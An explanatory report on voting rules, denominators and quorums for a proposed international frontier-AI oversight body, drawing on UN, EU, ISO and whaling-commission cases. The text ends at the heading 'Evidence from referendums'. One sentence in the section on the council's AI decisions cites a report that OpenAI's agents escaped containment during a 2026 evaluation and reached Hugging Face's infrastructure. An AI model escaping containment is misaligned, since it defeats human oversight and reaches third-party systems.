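# Voting rules for international AI governance bodies when members are absent

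## What a voting rule must settle when a member is missing

A voting rule is the set of provisions a body uses to turn its members' votes into a decision. International organisations set theirs out in a founding treaty, rules of procedure, or both. The best-known provision is the majority a proposal needs, and when every member attends, it is nearly the only one that matters. But members are often missing. A mission with only a few diplomats cannot cover every meeting, a government under pressure from two larger ones may prefer to stay away, and a state may have lost its vote over unpaid dues. The result can then depend on how the body counts missing members, how many members must attend, and what happens if the body fails to decide.

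Governments are discussing an international body for frontier AI developers, the companies and institutions that train the most capable general-purpose artificial intelligence (AI) models. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission had called for mandatory testing of frontier AI and a possible international oversight body. Such a body would need a voting rule and could not count on full attendance. The Russian outlet CNews (2026) reported in *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ* that at the UN Security Council in September 2026, the United States firmly opposed global governance of AI, while China asked for limits and close cooperation.

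### The parts of a voting rule

The *Rules of Procedure* of the United Nations General Assembly, which has 193 member states, contain provisions short enough to show how each part works.

Members are the states, organisations or persons with the right to vote. Some bodies admit only states, while others also admit companies or civil society. Where a body counts the votes of each class of member separately, each class is called a member group.

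A voting rule must also settle how many votes each member has. In the General Assembly each member has one, but in other bodies votes may depend on money. *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (Forethought, 2026), a research note that its author calls rough, lists the World Bank, where votes depend mainly on shares of capital, and the fusion-energy project ITER, where the European Union has 45 percent of the votes against 10 percent for other members. Where members have equal votes, every absence removes the same number of votes. At ITER, the EU's absence would remove nearly half of the total.

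The threshold is the share or number of yes votes that a proposal needs. The UN General Assembly takes most decisions by simple majority, but it requires two thirds for "important questions", including the budget, the admission of new members and recommendations on peace and security. Posner and Sykes, as summarised by Forethought, argue that raising the threshold towards unanimity makes decisions harder to reach but lowers the risk that a majority exploits the rest. A veto is the power of one member to stop a decision by voting against it. Consensus means adopting a proposal without a vote when no member taking part formally objects.

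A voting rule that requires two thirds must specify the denominator, the total against which yes votes are measured. A fixed denominator is based on the number of seats and stays the same when members are missing. The UN General Assembly usually counts only members "present and voting", which in UN usage means those that vote yes or no, so both abstentions and absences shrink the denominator. But the same states use a fixed total for at least one purpose. According to a UN legal opinion from when the organization had 150 members, holding a session away from headquarters requires an absolute majority of the membership if the states decide between sessions, but only a majority of those present and voting if the Assembly decides during a session.

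A vote can pass or fail depending on whether the rule counts only members voting yes or no, or the whole membership. In November 2026 the Assembly's Second Committee, which handles economic and financial questions, approved a Russian draft resolution on AI by 79 votes to 57. Those 79 votes were 58 percent of the 136 members that voted yes or no, but 41 percent of all 193 members. If the committee had required a majority of the whole membership, the draft would have fallen 18 votes short of the 97 needed. EconoTimes (2026) reported 47 abstentions in *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote*, while CNews reported 42. The discrepancy does not affect the result, because the committee's total excludes both abstainers and the 10 or 15 members that took no part.

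A quorum is the number of members that must be present for a body to take a valid decision. The Assembly's president may open a debate with a third of the members present, but a decision requires a majority to be present. A member that abstains therefore counts towards the quorum but not towards the votes cast, while an absent member counts towards neither. Forethought cites a 1980 study by Zamora, which found that most organisations likewise combined a quorum of half the membership with a simple majority of the votes cast.

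Last, the rule must set a default outcome, which takes effect if the body reaches no valid decision by the deadline. The Assembly has a similar rule for ties. It votes again within 48 hours, and if the second vote is also a tie, the proposal counts as rejected and things stay as they were. For a regulator, the effect of leaving things as they were depends on whether companies need approval before they act. If they do, a failure to decide stops them, and if they may act until ordered to stop, it lets them carry on.

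### The kinds of missing vote

A member is absent if it has the right to vote but takes no part in the vote, either because it is unable to or because it is unwilling. These two kinds of absence have little else in common.

States that are unable to take part usually lack staff or money. Vlcek (2023), in *Who cares about the UN General Assembly?*, studied the size of national delegations from 1993 to 2016 and found that the United States and Russia generally send the biggest. Sweden, Finland, Norway and Switzerland also send big ones, so a small population alone does not keep a state from staffing its delegation, though a small budget may. A state can also send a delegate and still have no position on an item. According to *Why do state change positions in the United Nations General Assembly?*, states with limited capacity struggle to work out their own position on every item and focus on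 the few that most affect their national interests.

Other members could attend but choose not to. Some openly boycott a vote to deny the decision legitimacy. In the early 1990s, most parties to the Antarctic Treaty stayed away when the General Assembly voted on resolutions that indirectly criticised them. Others are absent more quietly. A delegation may vote on several resolutions, miss the contested one and return for the next, which lets it avoid openly siding with either camp and seldom draws press attention.

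An abstention is more visible than an absence. The member takes part in the meeting but declines to vote yes or no, and a recorded vote lists it among the abstainers. Other states interpret an abstention differently depending on who abstains. *When It Comes to U.N. Diplomacy, Not All Abstentions Are Equal*, in World Politics Review, describes the Security Council's March 2011 vote on military action in Libya. Western officials welcomed the abstentions of Russia and China, which allowed the resolution to pass, but Germany's allies saw its abstention as a betrayal.

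Recusal means that a member must sit out a vote because it has a stake in the outcome, even if it is present, willing to vote and well staffed. On an AI council, the clearest case is a vote on an order against a company that holds a seat. It is harder to decide whether the company's home government should also sit out.

A suspended member has lost its vote, usually as a penalty. Under Article 19 of the UN Charter, a state loses its vote in the General Assembly once its arrears reach its contributions for the preceding two full years. Venezuela and eight other countries lost theirs under this rule, as the news agency Report (2026) noted in February 2026 in *Venezuela, eight other countries lose voting rights at UN General Assembly*. But the Assembly may let a state vote if the failure to pay is beyond its control, and ISHR, a human rights organisation that follows the UN, cites São Tomé and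 Príncipe as an example. Hug (2023), in *With a little help from my friends?*, adds that some defaulters keep their vote because the committee that proposes suspensions has leeway in choosing whom to name. According to *Is the U.S. at risk of losing its vote at the UN?*, the United States owed more than a year's contributions by the end of September 2025, though not quite enough to lose its vote for 2026.

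Any council whose members serve fixed terms can have a vacant seat, with no member at all, if the election of a successor drags on. The General Assembly's election rules set no limit on the number of ballots, so when a candidate needs a two-thirds majority, balloting continues until somebody gets one.

### Why one rule rarely suits them all

A small state may miss a vote because its delegation has no staff, while a large power may stay away as a boycott. If the body measures yes votes against all seats, each absence has the effect of a no vote. The small state's absence then counts against proposals it may well favour, and the large power gets the no it wanted without having to defend it in public. If the body leaves absentees out of the total, the boycott loses much of its force, but the small state also loses its say, and a handful of members may end up deciding for everyone.

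A small delegation can use longer notice, a way to vote from its capital, or someone to vote in its place. That could be an alternate (a substitute whom the member appoints in advance to sit and vote for its representative) or another member that holds its proxy (the authority to cast its vote). These measures do not work against a boycott, because the government wants to be absent. The body can then only proceed without the member or wait for it, and waiting lets large members stop business by not attending.

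Suspension and recusal raise a different problem. If a measure still needs yes votes from a majority of all seats, a member that cannot vote has the same effect as one that votes no. This is perverse in the case of recusal, because a company barred from voting on an order against itself would still help defeat it.

A voting rule can treat suspensions, recusals and vacancies separately, because a secretariat can look up which of these applies. Separate provisions for each reason work badly for absences, because a government can present a boycott as an unavoidable absence. When Israel missed a General Assembly vote on Crimea in 2014, it blamed a strike at its foreign ministry, and American officials rejected the explanation. A body that excused only unavoidable absences would need somebody to judge such explanations, and few governments would welcome the inquiry. It is probably wiser to base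 the rule on facts that anyone can check, such as whether the member had named an alternate or how many meetings in a row it has missed.

### A council with 15 seats

A hypothetical council has 15 seats, all filled, and each member has one vote. On one proposal, seven members vote yes, three vote no, two abstain and three are absent. Whether the proposal passes depends on the voting rule.

### What such a council would decide about AI

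Suppose that the council oversees frontier AI developers. It might send inspectors into laboratories and data centres, limit the capabilities a model may have at release or the compute (computing power) used to train it, or order a developer to pause a training run or withdraw a model. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, hold that it is possible to constrain development and deployment in ways that others can verify and independently audit. The council can leave a limit on compute until its next scheduled meeting, but it may need to order a pause sooner. Biometric Update, in *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?*, describes a July 2026 evaluation, before the systems reached customers, in which OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) escaped containment and reached the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a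 company that hosts AI models. Once a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, are out of the developer's control, nobody can recall them. A council that takes three weeks to assemble a quorum would be too late in both situations.

No council of this kind exists, though many have been proposed. *International AI Institutions* (Maas and Villalobos, 2023) reviews 49 proposals for new AI institutions, some of them for enforcing restrictions or responding to emergencies, and leaves open whether such institutions should decide by consensus or by simple majority. Existing bodies include a UN scientific panel, a UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance and a network of national AI safety institutes, all listed in *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2025). Another is the World AI Cooperation Organization, whose founding agreement 29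 countries signed in Shanghai in July 2026 (Xinhua, 2026, *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization*).

As of early December 2026, none of the four appears to have the power to issue binding orders to developers. Binding duties come from governments and the European Union; Biometric Update cites California law and the EU's AI Act. The newest international texts are voluntary. In November, governments and companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, endorsed a French-led declaration that *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without 'teeth,' what can it do?* (Global News) describes as non-binding. The French announcement included no timetable or sanctions, according to *International security of the AI* (Libnanews, 2026). On 4 December, *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* (LaCasse) reported that several of the same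 companies had signed ten further principles, also as pledges.

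## Which members are counted in the total

The seven yes votes in the 15-seat council amount to 70 percent support, 58 percent or 47 percent, depending on the denominator. If Y stands for yes votes, N for no votes, A for abstentions and M for all members, the three usual ways to measure support are:

- votes cast: Y ÷ (Y + N)
- members present: Y ÷ (Y + N + A)
- all members: Y ÷ M

The council had three no votes, two abstentions and three absent members, which gives these results:

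| Denominator | Total | Share voting yes | Yes votes needed for a simple majority | Yes votes needed for two thirds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Votes cast | 10 | 70% | 6 | 7 |
| Members present | 12 | 58% | 7 | 8 |
| All members | 15 | 47% | 8 | 10 |

Seven yes votes are a two-thirds majority of the votes cast, but only a simple majority of the members present and less than half of all 15 members. A founding treaty that requires "a two-thirds majority" without specifying the total does not settle whether the vote passes.

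International bodies variously count votes cast, members present, or all members. The UN General Assembly normally counts votes cast. The judges of the International Court of Justice decide by a majority of those present. Amending the UN Charter takes two thirds of all the Assembly's members. Vetoes aside, the Security Council needs nine yes votes from its 15 members, however many vote.

### When an absence works as a no

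If the council counts only votes cast, absences and abstentions have no effect on the result. If it counts members present, an abstention has the same effect as a no vote because it raises the total without adding a yes, while an absence still has no effect. A delegate who does not want to obstruct a proposal can therefore leave the room before the vote. If the council counts all members, abstaining, staying away and voting no all have the same effect.

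An absence that is neutral in this sense can still decide the result, because the member's vote might have changed it. If the council requires two thirds of votes cast and one of the three absent members turns up and votes no, support falls from seven of 10 votes to seven of 11, or 64 percent, and the proposal fails. A two-thirds threshold requires at least twice as many yes votes as no votes, so the absence of one opponent offsets the absence of two supporters.

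### The General Assembly's rule

Article 18 of the UN Charter sets the General Assembly's two thresholds and measures both against members "present and voting", but does not define the phrase. The Assembly's rules of procedure define it in rule 86, under which members that abstain are "considered as not voting".

A United Nations legal memorandum of December 1977 advised that the Assembly cannot replace the majorities set in the Charter with different ones, either in its rules or for a single decision. The Assembly can only move a type of question from one threshold to the other. Under Article 18, a simple majority can add a new category to the list of important questions, so a narrow majority can make all later proposals of that type harder to pass.

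The same memorandum explains why the UN counts all members when governments decide by correspondence between sessions. Without a meeting there is no attendance to check, so the full membership is the only total left. An AI council that votes by email would face the same problem. If it measured yes votes against votes cast in meetings but against all members in email votes, a proposal that passed easily in a meeting could fail by email with identical votes.

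The Assembly counts all its members, including those absent from the meeting, when it elects judges to the International Court of Justice. A candidate needs an absolute majority, which means votes from more than half of all members.

### The vote on the UN's AI panel

In February 2026 the General Assembly voted on the 40 experts whom the Secretary-General had recommended for the Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* (2026), 117 members voted in favour, two voted against (Paraguay and the United States) and two abstained (Tunisia and Ukraine). A speech-recognition transcript of the meeting, the United Nations' *General Assembly* (2026), shows the president announcing the same figures. Neither document is an official record.

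The Assembly has 193 members, so 72 of them cast no vote and did not abstain either. The effect of the denominator is large:

| Denominator | Total | Share voting yes | Yes votes needed for two thirds | Result at two thirds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Votes cast | 119 | 98% | 80 | passes by 37 |
| Members voting or abstaining | 121 | 97% | 81 | passes by 36 |
| All members | 193 | 61% | 129 | fails by 12 |

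Appointing experts is not among the important questions the Charter names, so the list of experts needed only a simple majority of votes cast. It would also have passed if an absolute majority of 97 had been required. It would have failed only under the rule for amending the Charter, even though just two members voted against it.

The 72 absent members probably did not oppose the list. Uruguay backed it on behalf of the Group of 77 and China, a bloc of more than 130 developing countries, and Cyprus welcomed the panel for the EU's 27 members and 15 other states. A bloc's statement does not bind its members (Paraguay belongs to the Group of 77 and voted no), but these two blocs together have far more than 129 members, which is two thirds of the full membership. If the list had needed that many votes, it would have failed because supporters were absent.

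Ukraine's abstention shows why abstainers should not be treated as opponents. Its representative supported the creation of the panel but objected to one of the 40 experts, who had been nominated by Russia, over a possible conflict of interest. He could not vote against that expert alone because the Assembly was voting on the whole list. If the total had included all members present, his abstention would have had the effect of a vote against the other 39 as well.

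The denominator mattered only because the United States asked for a recorded vote, which any member may do. The Assembly had created the panel in August 2025 by consensus. When a body adopts a text by consensus, there is no total to measure, and an absent member has no influence because it is not there to object. At the same meeting the Assembly did vote on cooperation with the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics. According to United Nations coverage, the result was 114 in favour, one against and 19 abstentions. That is 99 percent of votes cast, 85 percent if abstentions are counted and 59 percent of all members. This text also had one opponent and would have fallen short of two thirds of all members.

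### The Council of the European Union

The Council of the European Union, where ministers from the 27 member states vote on EU laws, counts every state and its population in the totals for most of its legislation, even if the state is absent or abstains. When the Council votes on a proposal from the European Commission, a qualified majority is at least 55 percent of the member states (15 of the 27), representing at least 65 percent of the EU's population. An absence or abstention therefore has the same effect on adoption as a vote against.

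The June 2024 vote on the EU's Nature Restoration Law shows how counting absent and abstaining members in the total can change the result. Twenty states with 66.07 percent of the population voted in favour, six voted against, and Belgium abstained. Austria, with about 2 percent of the population, was among the 20 because its environment minister voted yes against the wishes of her chancellor. If she had abstained or missed the meeting, support would have dropped to about 64 percent, and the law would have failed. If the Council had counted only the population of states voting yes or no, support without Austria would have been about 67 percent, and the law would still have passed.

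The EU treaties require a blocking minority to include at least four states, which limits what a few large states can do by withholding their votes. Germany, France and Italy together have nearly half of the EU's population, so without this rule they could stop any proposal by all abstaining. With the rule, the proposal passes if the other 24 states vote yes.

An abstention in the Council helps to defeat an ordinary law, but it does not block a decision that requires unanimity, as most foreign policy decisions do. Article 238 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union provides that abstentions by members "present in person or represented" do not prevent unanimity. A minister with doubts can therefore let such a decision through by abstaining. Governments that sit in several international bodies have to keep track of these differences, so it would help if a new body stated the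 effect of an abstention in its rules.

### Members that have lost their vote

The denominator can also change when members gain or lose the right to vote. Under Article 19 of the UN Charter, for example, a state can lose its vote over arrears but remain a member.

This list changes during the year. In September 2025 four members were in arrears under Article 19, according to the United Nations' *Letter dated 3 September 2025 from the Secretary-General* (2025). In February 2026, at the meeting that appointed the AI panel, the Assembly noted that Ghana, Saint Vincent and the Grenadines and Togo had paid enough to bring their arrears below the limit.

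The Assembly also decides which debtors may vote anyway, so other governments determine whether a member in arrears has a vote. In October 2025 it accepted that Bolivia and São Tomé and Príncipe had failed to pay for reasons beyond their control and let both vote until the end of the session. Afghanistan went without an exemption for the second year running. The United Nations' *General Assembly Endorses Awaza Political Declaration of Commitment to Landlocked Developing Countries* records that Afghanistan's representative blamed the arrears largely on the Taliban and called the refusal "deeply concerning and disheartening".

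Large members can come close to the limit too. In May 2026 the UN said the United States owed it more than $4 billion, a figure the US government disputed. In August Eugene Chen, a former UN official, expected the United States to lose its vote in January 2027 unless it made further payments, according to The Korea Times' *US plans $725 mil. payment towards its large UN debt* (2026). The next month the United States paid US$725 million towards the regular budget and US$102 million for peacekeeping. A UN spokesperson said the country was no longer in danger of losing its vote for 2027, according to The Straits Times' *US pays $926 million to UN, easing its debt dispute*, whose headline gives the larger payment in Singapore dollars.

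When the Assembly counts votes cast, a suspension only removes one possible vote. A body that counts all members has to decide whether a suspended member still belongs to the total. Suppose two of the three absent members of the 15-seat council are suspended for not paying, and the proposal has seven yes votes. If the total stays at 15, the proposal needs eight and fails. If the council counts only the 13 members entitled to vote, the proposal needs seven and passes.

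A good argument for the smaller total is that a member opposed to the council's work could otherwise stop paying, lose its vote and still obstruct proposals as effectively as before. The EU treaties avoid this problem when the EU suspends a state's voting rights over a serious breach of EU values, because the Council then calculates the qualified majority from the remaining states and their populations.

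The 117 yes votes in the AI panel vote would have met a two-thirds requirement only if at least 18 of the 193 members had been suspended and excluded from the total.

Losing the vote matters much more in a body that works by consensus, because the member loses its power to object. The Collective Security Treaty Organization (CSTO), a Russian-led military alliance, decides everything except procedure by consensus. In November 2026 it took away Armenia's vote over unpaid dues (Xinhua, *Armenia loses voting rights in Russia-led security alliance over unpaid membership dues*, 2026). The alliance's charter provides for this once a member owes more than two years of contributions. The other members can now adopt decisions that Armenia would have blocked. The penalty looks like a weak way to collect the money, because Armenia's prime minister had already told parliament that he favoured leaving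 the alliance.

### Members that stop voting

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO), whose members are national standards bodies, penalises members for not voting. A national body that joins an ISO technical committee as a participating member must vote on the committee's drafts. If it fails to vote on a draft standard at the main ballots, ISO's chief executive reminds it of this duty. If the body doesn't reply satisfactorily, it becomes an observer, and it can ask to become a participating member again after 12 months.

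ISO can tolerate absences because it does not count absent members in the total. Under the ISO/IEC Directives, which contain its procedural rules, a draft passes if at least two thirds of the votes cast by participating members are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes cast are against. Abstentions do not count towards either share. The limit on votes against makes it easier to block a draft than a two-thirds threshold alone would. If the 15-seat council used these rules and voted seven to three in favour, the draft would meet the two-thirds test but still fail, because 30 percent of the votes were against.

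The ISO procedure would make more difference in a body that counts all members, because each member moved to observer status would leave the total. A long boycott would gradually lose its effect. If the 15-seat council moved its three absent members to observer status, seven yes votes would be a majority of the remaining 12. But the procedure is slow and would not help against the first boycott. It would also remove small delegations that miss votes for lack of staff, and a council most needs those members if it wants to represent more than the large powers.

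### Simple and absolute majorities in theory

A simple majority requires more yes votes than no votes, while an absolute majority requires yes votes from more than half of all members. The two rules can give different results only when a member is absent or abstains. *The Properties of Simple vs. Absolute Majority Rule* (Dougherty and Edward, 2010) compares them in those cases.

The mathematician Kenneth May proved in 1952 that, for a choice between two options, simple majority is the only rule that always gives a result (which may be a tie), treats all members alike, treats both options alike, and lets one member's change of mind break a tie. An absolute majority rule does not treat both options alike. If the 15-seat council votes seven to three for an order, the order fails because it needs eight votes. It would also fail if the vote were three to seven, so the rule favours whatever is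 already in place.

An absolute majority in the council is always eight votes, but the share of votes cast that this represents depends on attendance. It is 53 percent when all 15 members vote, 67 percent when 12 vote, and 80 percent when ten vote. When only eight vote, the proposal needs all of them. Absences can therefore turn an absolute majority into a supermajority requirement, and its size isn't known until the members have arrived. Governments that would never have agreed to an 80 percent threshold may face one when five members are absent.

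Abstention also changes how much influence a single vote has. *Ternary Voting Games* (Felsenthal and Machover, 1997) extended the standard measures of voting power, which had allowed only yes and no, to include abstention. To apply this approach to the council, suppose that each of the other 14 members votes yes, votes no or does neither, with equal probability and independently. Under simple majority, a member that votes instead of staying away changes the result 13 percent of the time with a yes vote and 12 percent with a no vote. Under absolute majority, the figures are 9 percent for a yes vote and zero for a no vote.

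These probabilities describe the rules, not the behavior of real governments, which do not vote at random. The zero, however, holds no matter how governments vote. When a body counts all members, an opponent can never affect the result by turning up to vote no.

### Protection against small majorities, and its price

Vermeule (2007), in *Absolute Majority Rules*, examines what such rules do and how they might be justified. The most persuasive justification is that they prevent a small group from deciding for everyone. When only the minimum of 97 members are present in the General Assembly and none abstain, 49 states, a quarter of the membership, can adopt a resolution. If many of those present abstain, far fewer are enough. In a 15-member council that needs eight members present, five could order a developer to withdraw a model over the objections of three, while the other seven were absent.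 Developers and their governments would have reason to question such an order. An absolute majority rule would require at least eight members to vote for it.

If the total includes all members, an absence has the same effect as a no vote. Opponents can then stay away without explaining their position, so the usual objection that this rule rewards absence is partly right. But staying away gives them no more power than voting no. A minimum attendance rule can be worse in this respect, since an absence can then stop a decision that a no vote could not. Counting all members has a greater effect on supporters, who have to attend while their opponents need not.

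Suppose, for example, that nine of the 15 members favour a proposal and six oppose it, that each member has an 80 percent chance of attending regardless of its views, and that everyone who attends votes. The proposal passes 89 percent of the time under simple majority, but only 44 percent of the time under absolute majority, because at least eight of the nine supporters have to be there. If only six members favour the proposal, it still passes 3 percent of the time under simple majority and never under absolute majority. In this example, choosing absolute majority over simple majority would lose the council nearly half of the decisions that most of its members want, in order to prevent an error that is already rare.

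That comparison favors simple majority because it assumes that absences are unrelated to opinions. They may well be related, for instance if a large power pressures the proposal's opponents to stay at home. The votes cast then exaggerate support, and a fixed denominator guards against this.

A body can get some of the protection at a lower price by combining two denominators. It can require more yes votes than no votes and, in addition, yes votes from a minimum share of all members that is well below half. Denmark does this for constitutional amendments, which need a majority of those voting in a referendum and at least 40 percent of the electorate. In a council of 15, a 40 percent minimum is six yes votes. The chance that a proposal passes, leaving aside any minimum attendance, is then:

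| Situation | Simple majority | Absolute majority | Simple majority with at least six yes votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine in favour, six against, each 80% likely to attend | 89% | 44% | 87% |
| Six in favour, nine against, each 80% likely to attend | 3% | 0% | 2% |
| Nine in favour, each 80% likely to attend; all six opponents boycott | nearly 100% | 44% | 91% |

The combined rule gives nearly the same results as simple majority in ordinary meetings, and it prevents five members from deciding for 15. It prevents few of the mistakes in the second row, because six supporters are enough to meet the minimum. A council more worried about those mistakes could raise the minimum to seven, but this would make the proposals in the first row harder to pass.

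An accurate membership list matters even when the required share of yes votes is low. In the 1979 referendum on a Scottish assembly, 51.6 percent of voters said yes, but the law also required yes votes from 40 percent of the electorate, and only 32.9 percent voted yes. Supporters complained that the electoral register included people who had died or had registered twice, which raised the number of yes votes needed. An international council has a much shorter list, but vacant seats and suspended members raise the same difficulty. On a 15-seat council with three vacancies, 40 percent is six votes if the council counts seats and five if it counts members.

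## How many members must attend

Few bodies require a minimum number of yes votes. Most guard against small majorities with a quorum, which sets how many members must be present but not how many must agree. A workable quorum rule specifies who counts as present, when the chair counts them, who may dispute the count and what happens if too few attend.

### Counting who is present

Under rule 67 of the United Nations rules of procedure, the General Assembly needs 65 of its 193 members present to open a debate and 97 to take a decision. The lower threshold for debate saves time because meetings can start before a majority has arrived. In 1971 a special committee of the Assembly complained that presiding officers very often could not open meetings for lack of a quorum, and it suggested lowering the requirement for everything except votes.

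"Present" can mean in the room, or registered at a conference that lasts a week. Under CITES, the treaty on trade in endangered species, the quorum is half of the parties that have sent a delegation, so states that stay at home do not raise it. CITES chairs have interpreted this to mean that half of those delegations must be in the room. In 2000 one CITES committee suspended a session for nine minutes because too few delegations were there. In a vote by post or email, returned ballots take the place of attendance. The International Whaling Commission (IWC) accepts such a vote only if a majority of its members return a ballot, so an opponent can help to defeat a proposal by not replying.

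The chair may count the members present once at the opening, before every vote, or only when somebody asks. Germany's parliament, the Bundestag, formally needs more than half of its members present, but it often passes laws with far fewer because no party asks for a count. When the right-wing AfD party asked for one in 2019, the chair refused, and the Federal Constitutional Court rejected the party's complaint.

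A delegate in the General Assembly who doubts that there is a quorum can raise a point of order, and the president must rule on it at once. Any delegate may appeal, and the ruling stands unless a majority of those voting overrule it. But if the president has ruled that fewer than 97 members are present, the Assembly arguably cannot vote on the appeal, because overruling the president is also a decision that requires a quorum. The president's count may then be final in practice.

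If too few members are present, the chair can adjourn, move to other business, or suspend the meeting while staff look for delegates. Adjourning delays business until the next meeting, so a committee that sits every day loses a morning, but a commission that meets every two years may lose two years.

### The fewest yes votes that can decide

The quorum and the voting threshold together determine how few members can bind the rest. If the quorum is Q and A of the members present abstain, then Q − A members vote yes or no at the smallest valid meeting. For a simple majority of votes cast, the minimum number of yes votes is the first whole number above (Q − A) ÷ 2. For a two-thirds majority, it is the first whole number at or above 2 × (Q − A) ÷ 3.

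According to Forethought, the usual combination is a quorum of half the membership and a simple majority of votes cast. Under these rules, about a quarter of the members can decide a question even if nobody abstains. In the General Assembly, that minimum is 49 yes votes, but important questions need a two-thirds majority, which raises it to 65, a third of the membership.

Abstentions can lower these numbers. The Russian draft on AI drew as many as 47 abstentions in the Second Committee. If 47 of 97 members present in the Assembly abstained, 26 yes votes from the remaining 50 would be enough, or 13 percent of the membership. If 96 abstained, one yes vote would be enough. If the threshold applied to all members present, at least 49 yes votes would be needed however many abstained.

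A higher quorum raises the minimum, but it also makes more meetings fail. The last column of this table assumes that each member of the 15-seat council has an 80 percent chance of attending, independently of the others:

| Quorum | Simple majority, no abstentions | Simple majority, three abstentions | Two thirds, no abstentions | Two thirds, three abstentions | Meetings that reach the quorum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
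| 8 | 5 | 3 | 6 | 4 | over 99% |
| 10 | 6 | 4 | 7 | 5 | 94% |
| 12 | 7 | 5 | 8 | 6 | 65% |

If the quorum were raised from eight members to 12, the minimum number of yes votes needed for a decision would rise by only two, but the council would be unable to decide at about one meeting in three. These figures do not account for boycotts.

### How opponents gain by leaving

In the council's example vote, seven members voted yes, three voted no and two abstained, so 12 were present. Suppose the quorum is eight and the chair counts the members present before each vote. If the three opponents walk out, nine members remain and the proposal passes. If they persuade the two abstainers to leave with them, seven remain and the council cannot decide. The five who left would have blocked a proposal they could not have defeated by voting, since even five no votes would have lost to seven yes votes.

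If P members are present and the quorum is Q, P − Q + 1 of them must leave to break the quorum. Supporters can be sure of a quorum only if they can form one on their own, which takes eight of the 15 members. If everyone else boycotts, a simple majority rule with a quorum of half the membership therefore becomes an absolute majority rule. Unlike an absolute majority rule, however, it can let a proposal pass because an opponent attended. If only seven supporters attend, the proposal fails for lack of a quorum, but if one opponent joins them to vote no, the council has a quorum and the proposal passes by seven to one.

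In August 2025, more than 50 Democrats in the Texas House of Representatives left the state to prevent a vote on new congressional districts. The House has 150 members and a quorum of two thirds, so 51 absences are enough to block a vote. With 62 seats, the Democrats were certain to lose if the vote went ahead. The absent members stayed away for two weeks, and the House passed the new map by 88 to 52 soon after they returned. A legislature can fine absent members or even order their arrest. An international body can do neither to a government, although a government that boycotts meetings may still lose some goodwill.

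### The dispute over a whale sanctuary

Opponents of a proposed whale sanctuary in the South Atlantic have twice denied the International Whaling Commission a quorum. Creating the sanctuary requires a change to the Commission's binding regulations, which needs three quarters of the votes cast. The quorum rule requires "attendance by a majority of the members" but does not specify whether this means attendance at the conference or in the room. In 2011, 21 members left before the vote, and the chair found that the Commission had no quorum. A working group then proposed that members without a vote should not count towards the quorum. Japan objected that a state that loses its vote is still a member, and the Commission left the rule unchanged.

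The same thing happened in October 2022 in Portorož, Slovenia. The Commission had 88 members, so it needed 45, but only 42 were in the room. The official report lists 16 members that stayed away. *Whales in the red n°3* (2022), by the French environmental group Robin des Bois, adds Cameroon as a 17th. Simmonds, the science director of the conservation group OceanCare, wrote that somebody later saw most of the missing delegates in a nearby hotel lobby, probably following the meeting online. According to Robin des Bois, they came back at 5:30 that afternoon.

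Supporters of the sanctuary argued that the missing delegations were attending the conference and therefore counted toward the quorum. The United States favoured the sanctuary but disagreed with this reading, because it thought a minority of members should not make such a decision. The chair ruled that there was no quorum. Some countries contested the ruling, according to the Australian Marine Conservation Society, but the vote did not take place.

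It is less clear whether the walkout changed the outcome. Humane Society International said that negotiations earlier in the week had suggested enough support for the sanctuary. But Robin des Bois counted 52 members present with the right to vote, and if all of them had voted, 14 no votes would have defeated the proposal. The absentees may have had 14 no votes, depending on how many were entitled to vote and would have voted no. Leaving was safer for them, because even a member without a vote can help break a quorum by leaving. If three of the absentees had returned to vote no, the Commission would have had the 45 members it needed for a quorum, and the sanctuary would probably have passed.

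The IWC agreed to take up the quorum first at its next meeting, in Lima in September 2024. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 23–27 September 2024* (2024) records that members considered three options and could not agree on any of them. The Commission can amend its rules of procedure by simple majority, but it sought consensus. The conservation group CCC Chile had warned that requiring consensus would let a single country keep the old rule.

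The acting chair, Nick Gales of Australia, then solved the problem for that meeting by interpreting the existing rule. According to the IWC's *CO2412 Recommendation 2024 by Consensus* (2024), he would establish the quorum at the start of each 90-minute session, and it would stand until the session ended. He would also announce in advance which sessions would take decisions. The ruling depended heavily on who was presiding. Australia supported the sanctuary, and Gales was in the chair only because the regular chair could not get a visa. The regular chair was from Guinea, which had taken part in the 2022 walkout.

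This time the Commission voted, with 40 members in favour and 14 against, according to Stanway's *South Atlantic whale sanctuary plan blocked at international meeting*. Three members abstained, according to The Maritime Executive's *IWC Member States Block Plans to Restart Commercial Whaling*. The votes in favour came to 74.1 percent, just below the required 75, so the proposal would have passed with one fewer vote against.

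The Lima vote is weak evidence that the ruling works, because attendance had also risen. CCC Chile's *Twisted rules whalers gain* (2024) describes how supporters had tried to bring enough friendly governments to form a quorum without the opponents. 68 governments attended. If the 14 that voted no had walked out, the remaining 54 would still have exceeded the quorum by nine, so the vote could have gone ahead even if attendance had been counted just before it.

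The Commission asked for two options for a new rule at its 2026 meeting in Hobart, Australia. It is unclear whether that meeting settled the matter. The meeting also voted on the sanctuary, which fell four votes short of three quarters, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *«Bittere Bilanz» in Hobart*. The newspaper cites Greenpeace as saying that two supporters, Finland and Luxembourg, were absent, though their two votes would not have closed the gap. Alberts (2026) reports in *International Whaling Commission rejects push to revive commercial whaling* that all 89 member governments attended, while Rhein-Zeitung puts the number at more than 60. The lower figure fits better with the absences Greenpeace described.

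### Evidence from referendums

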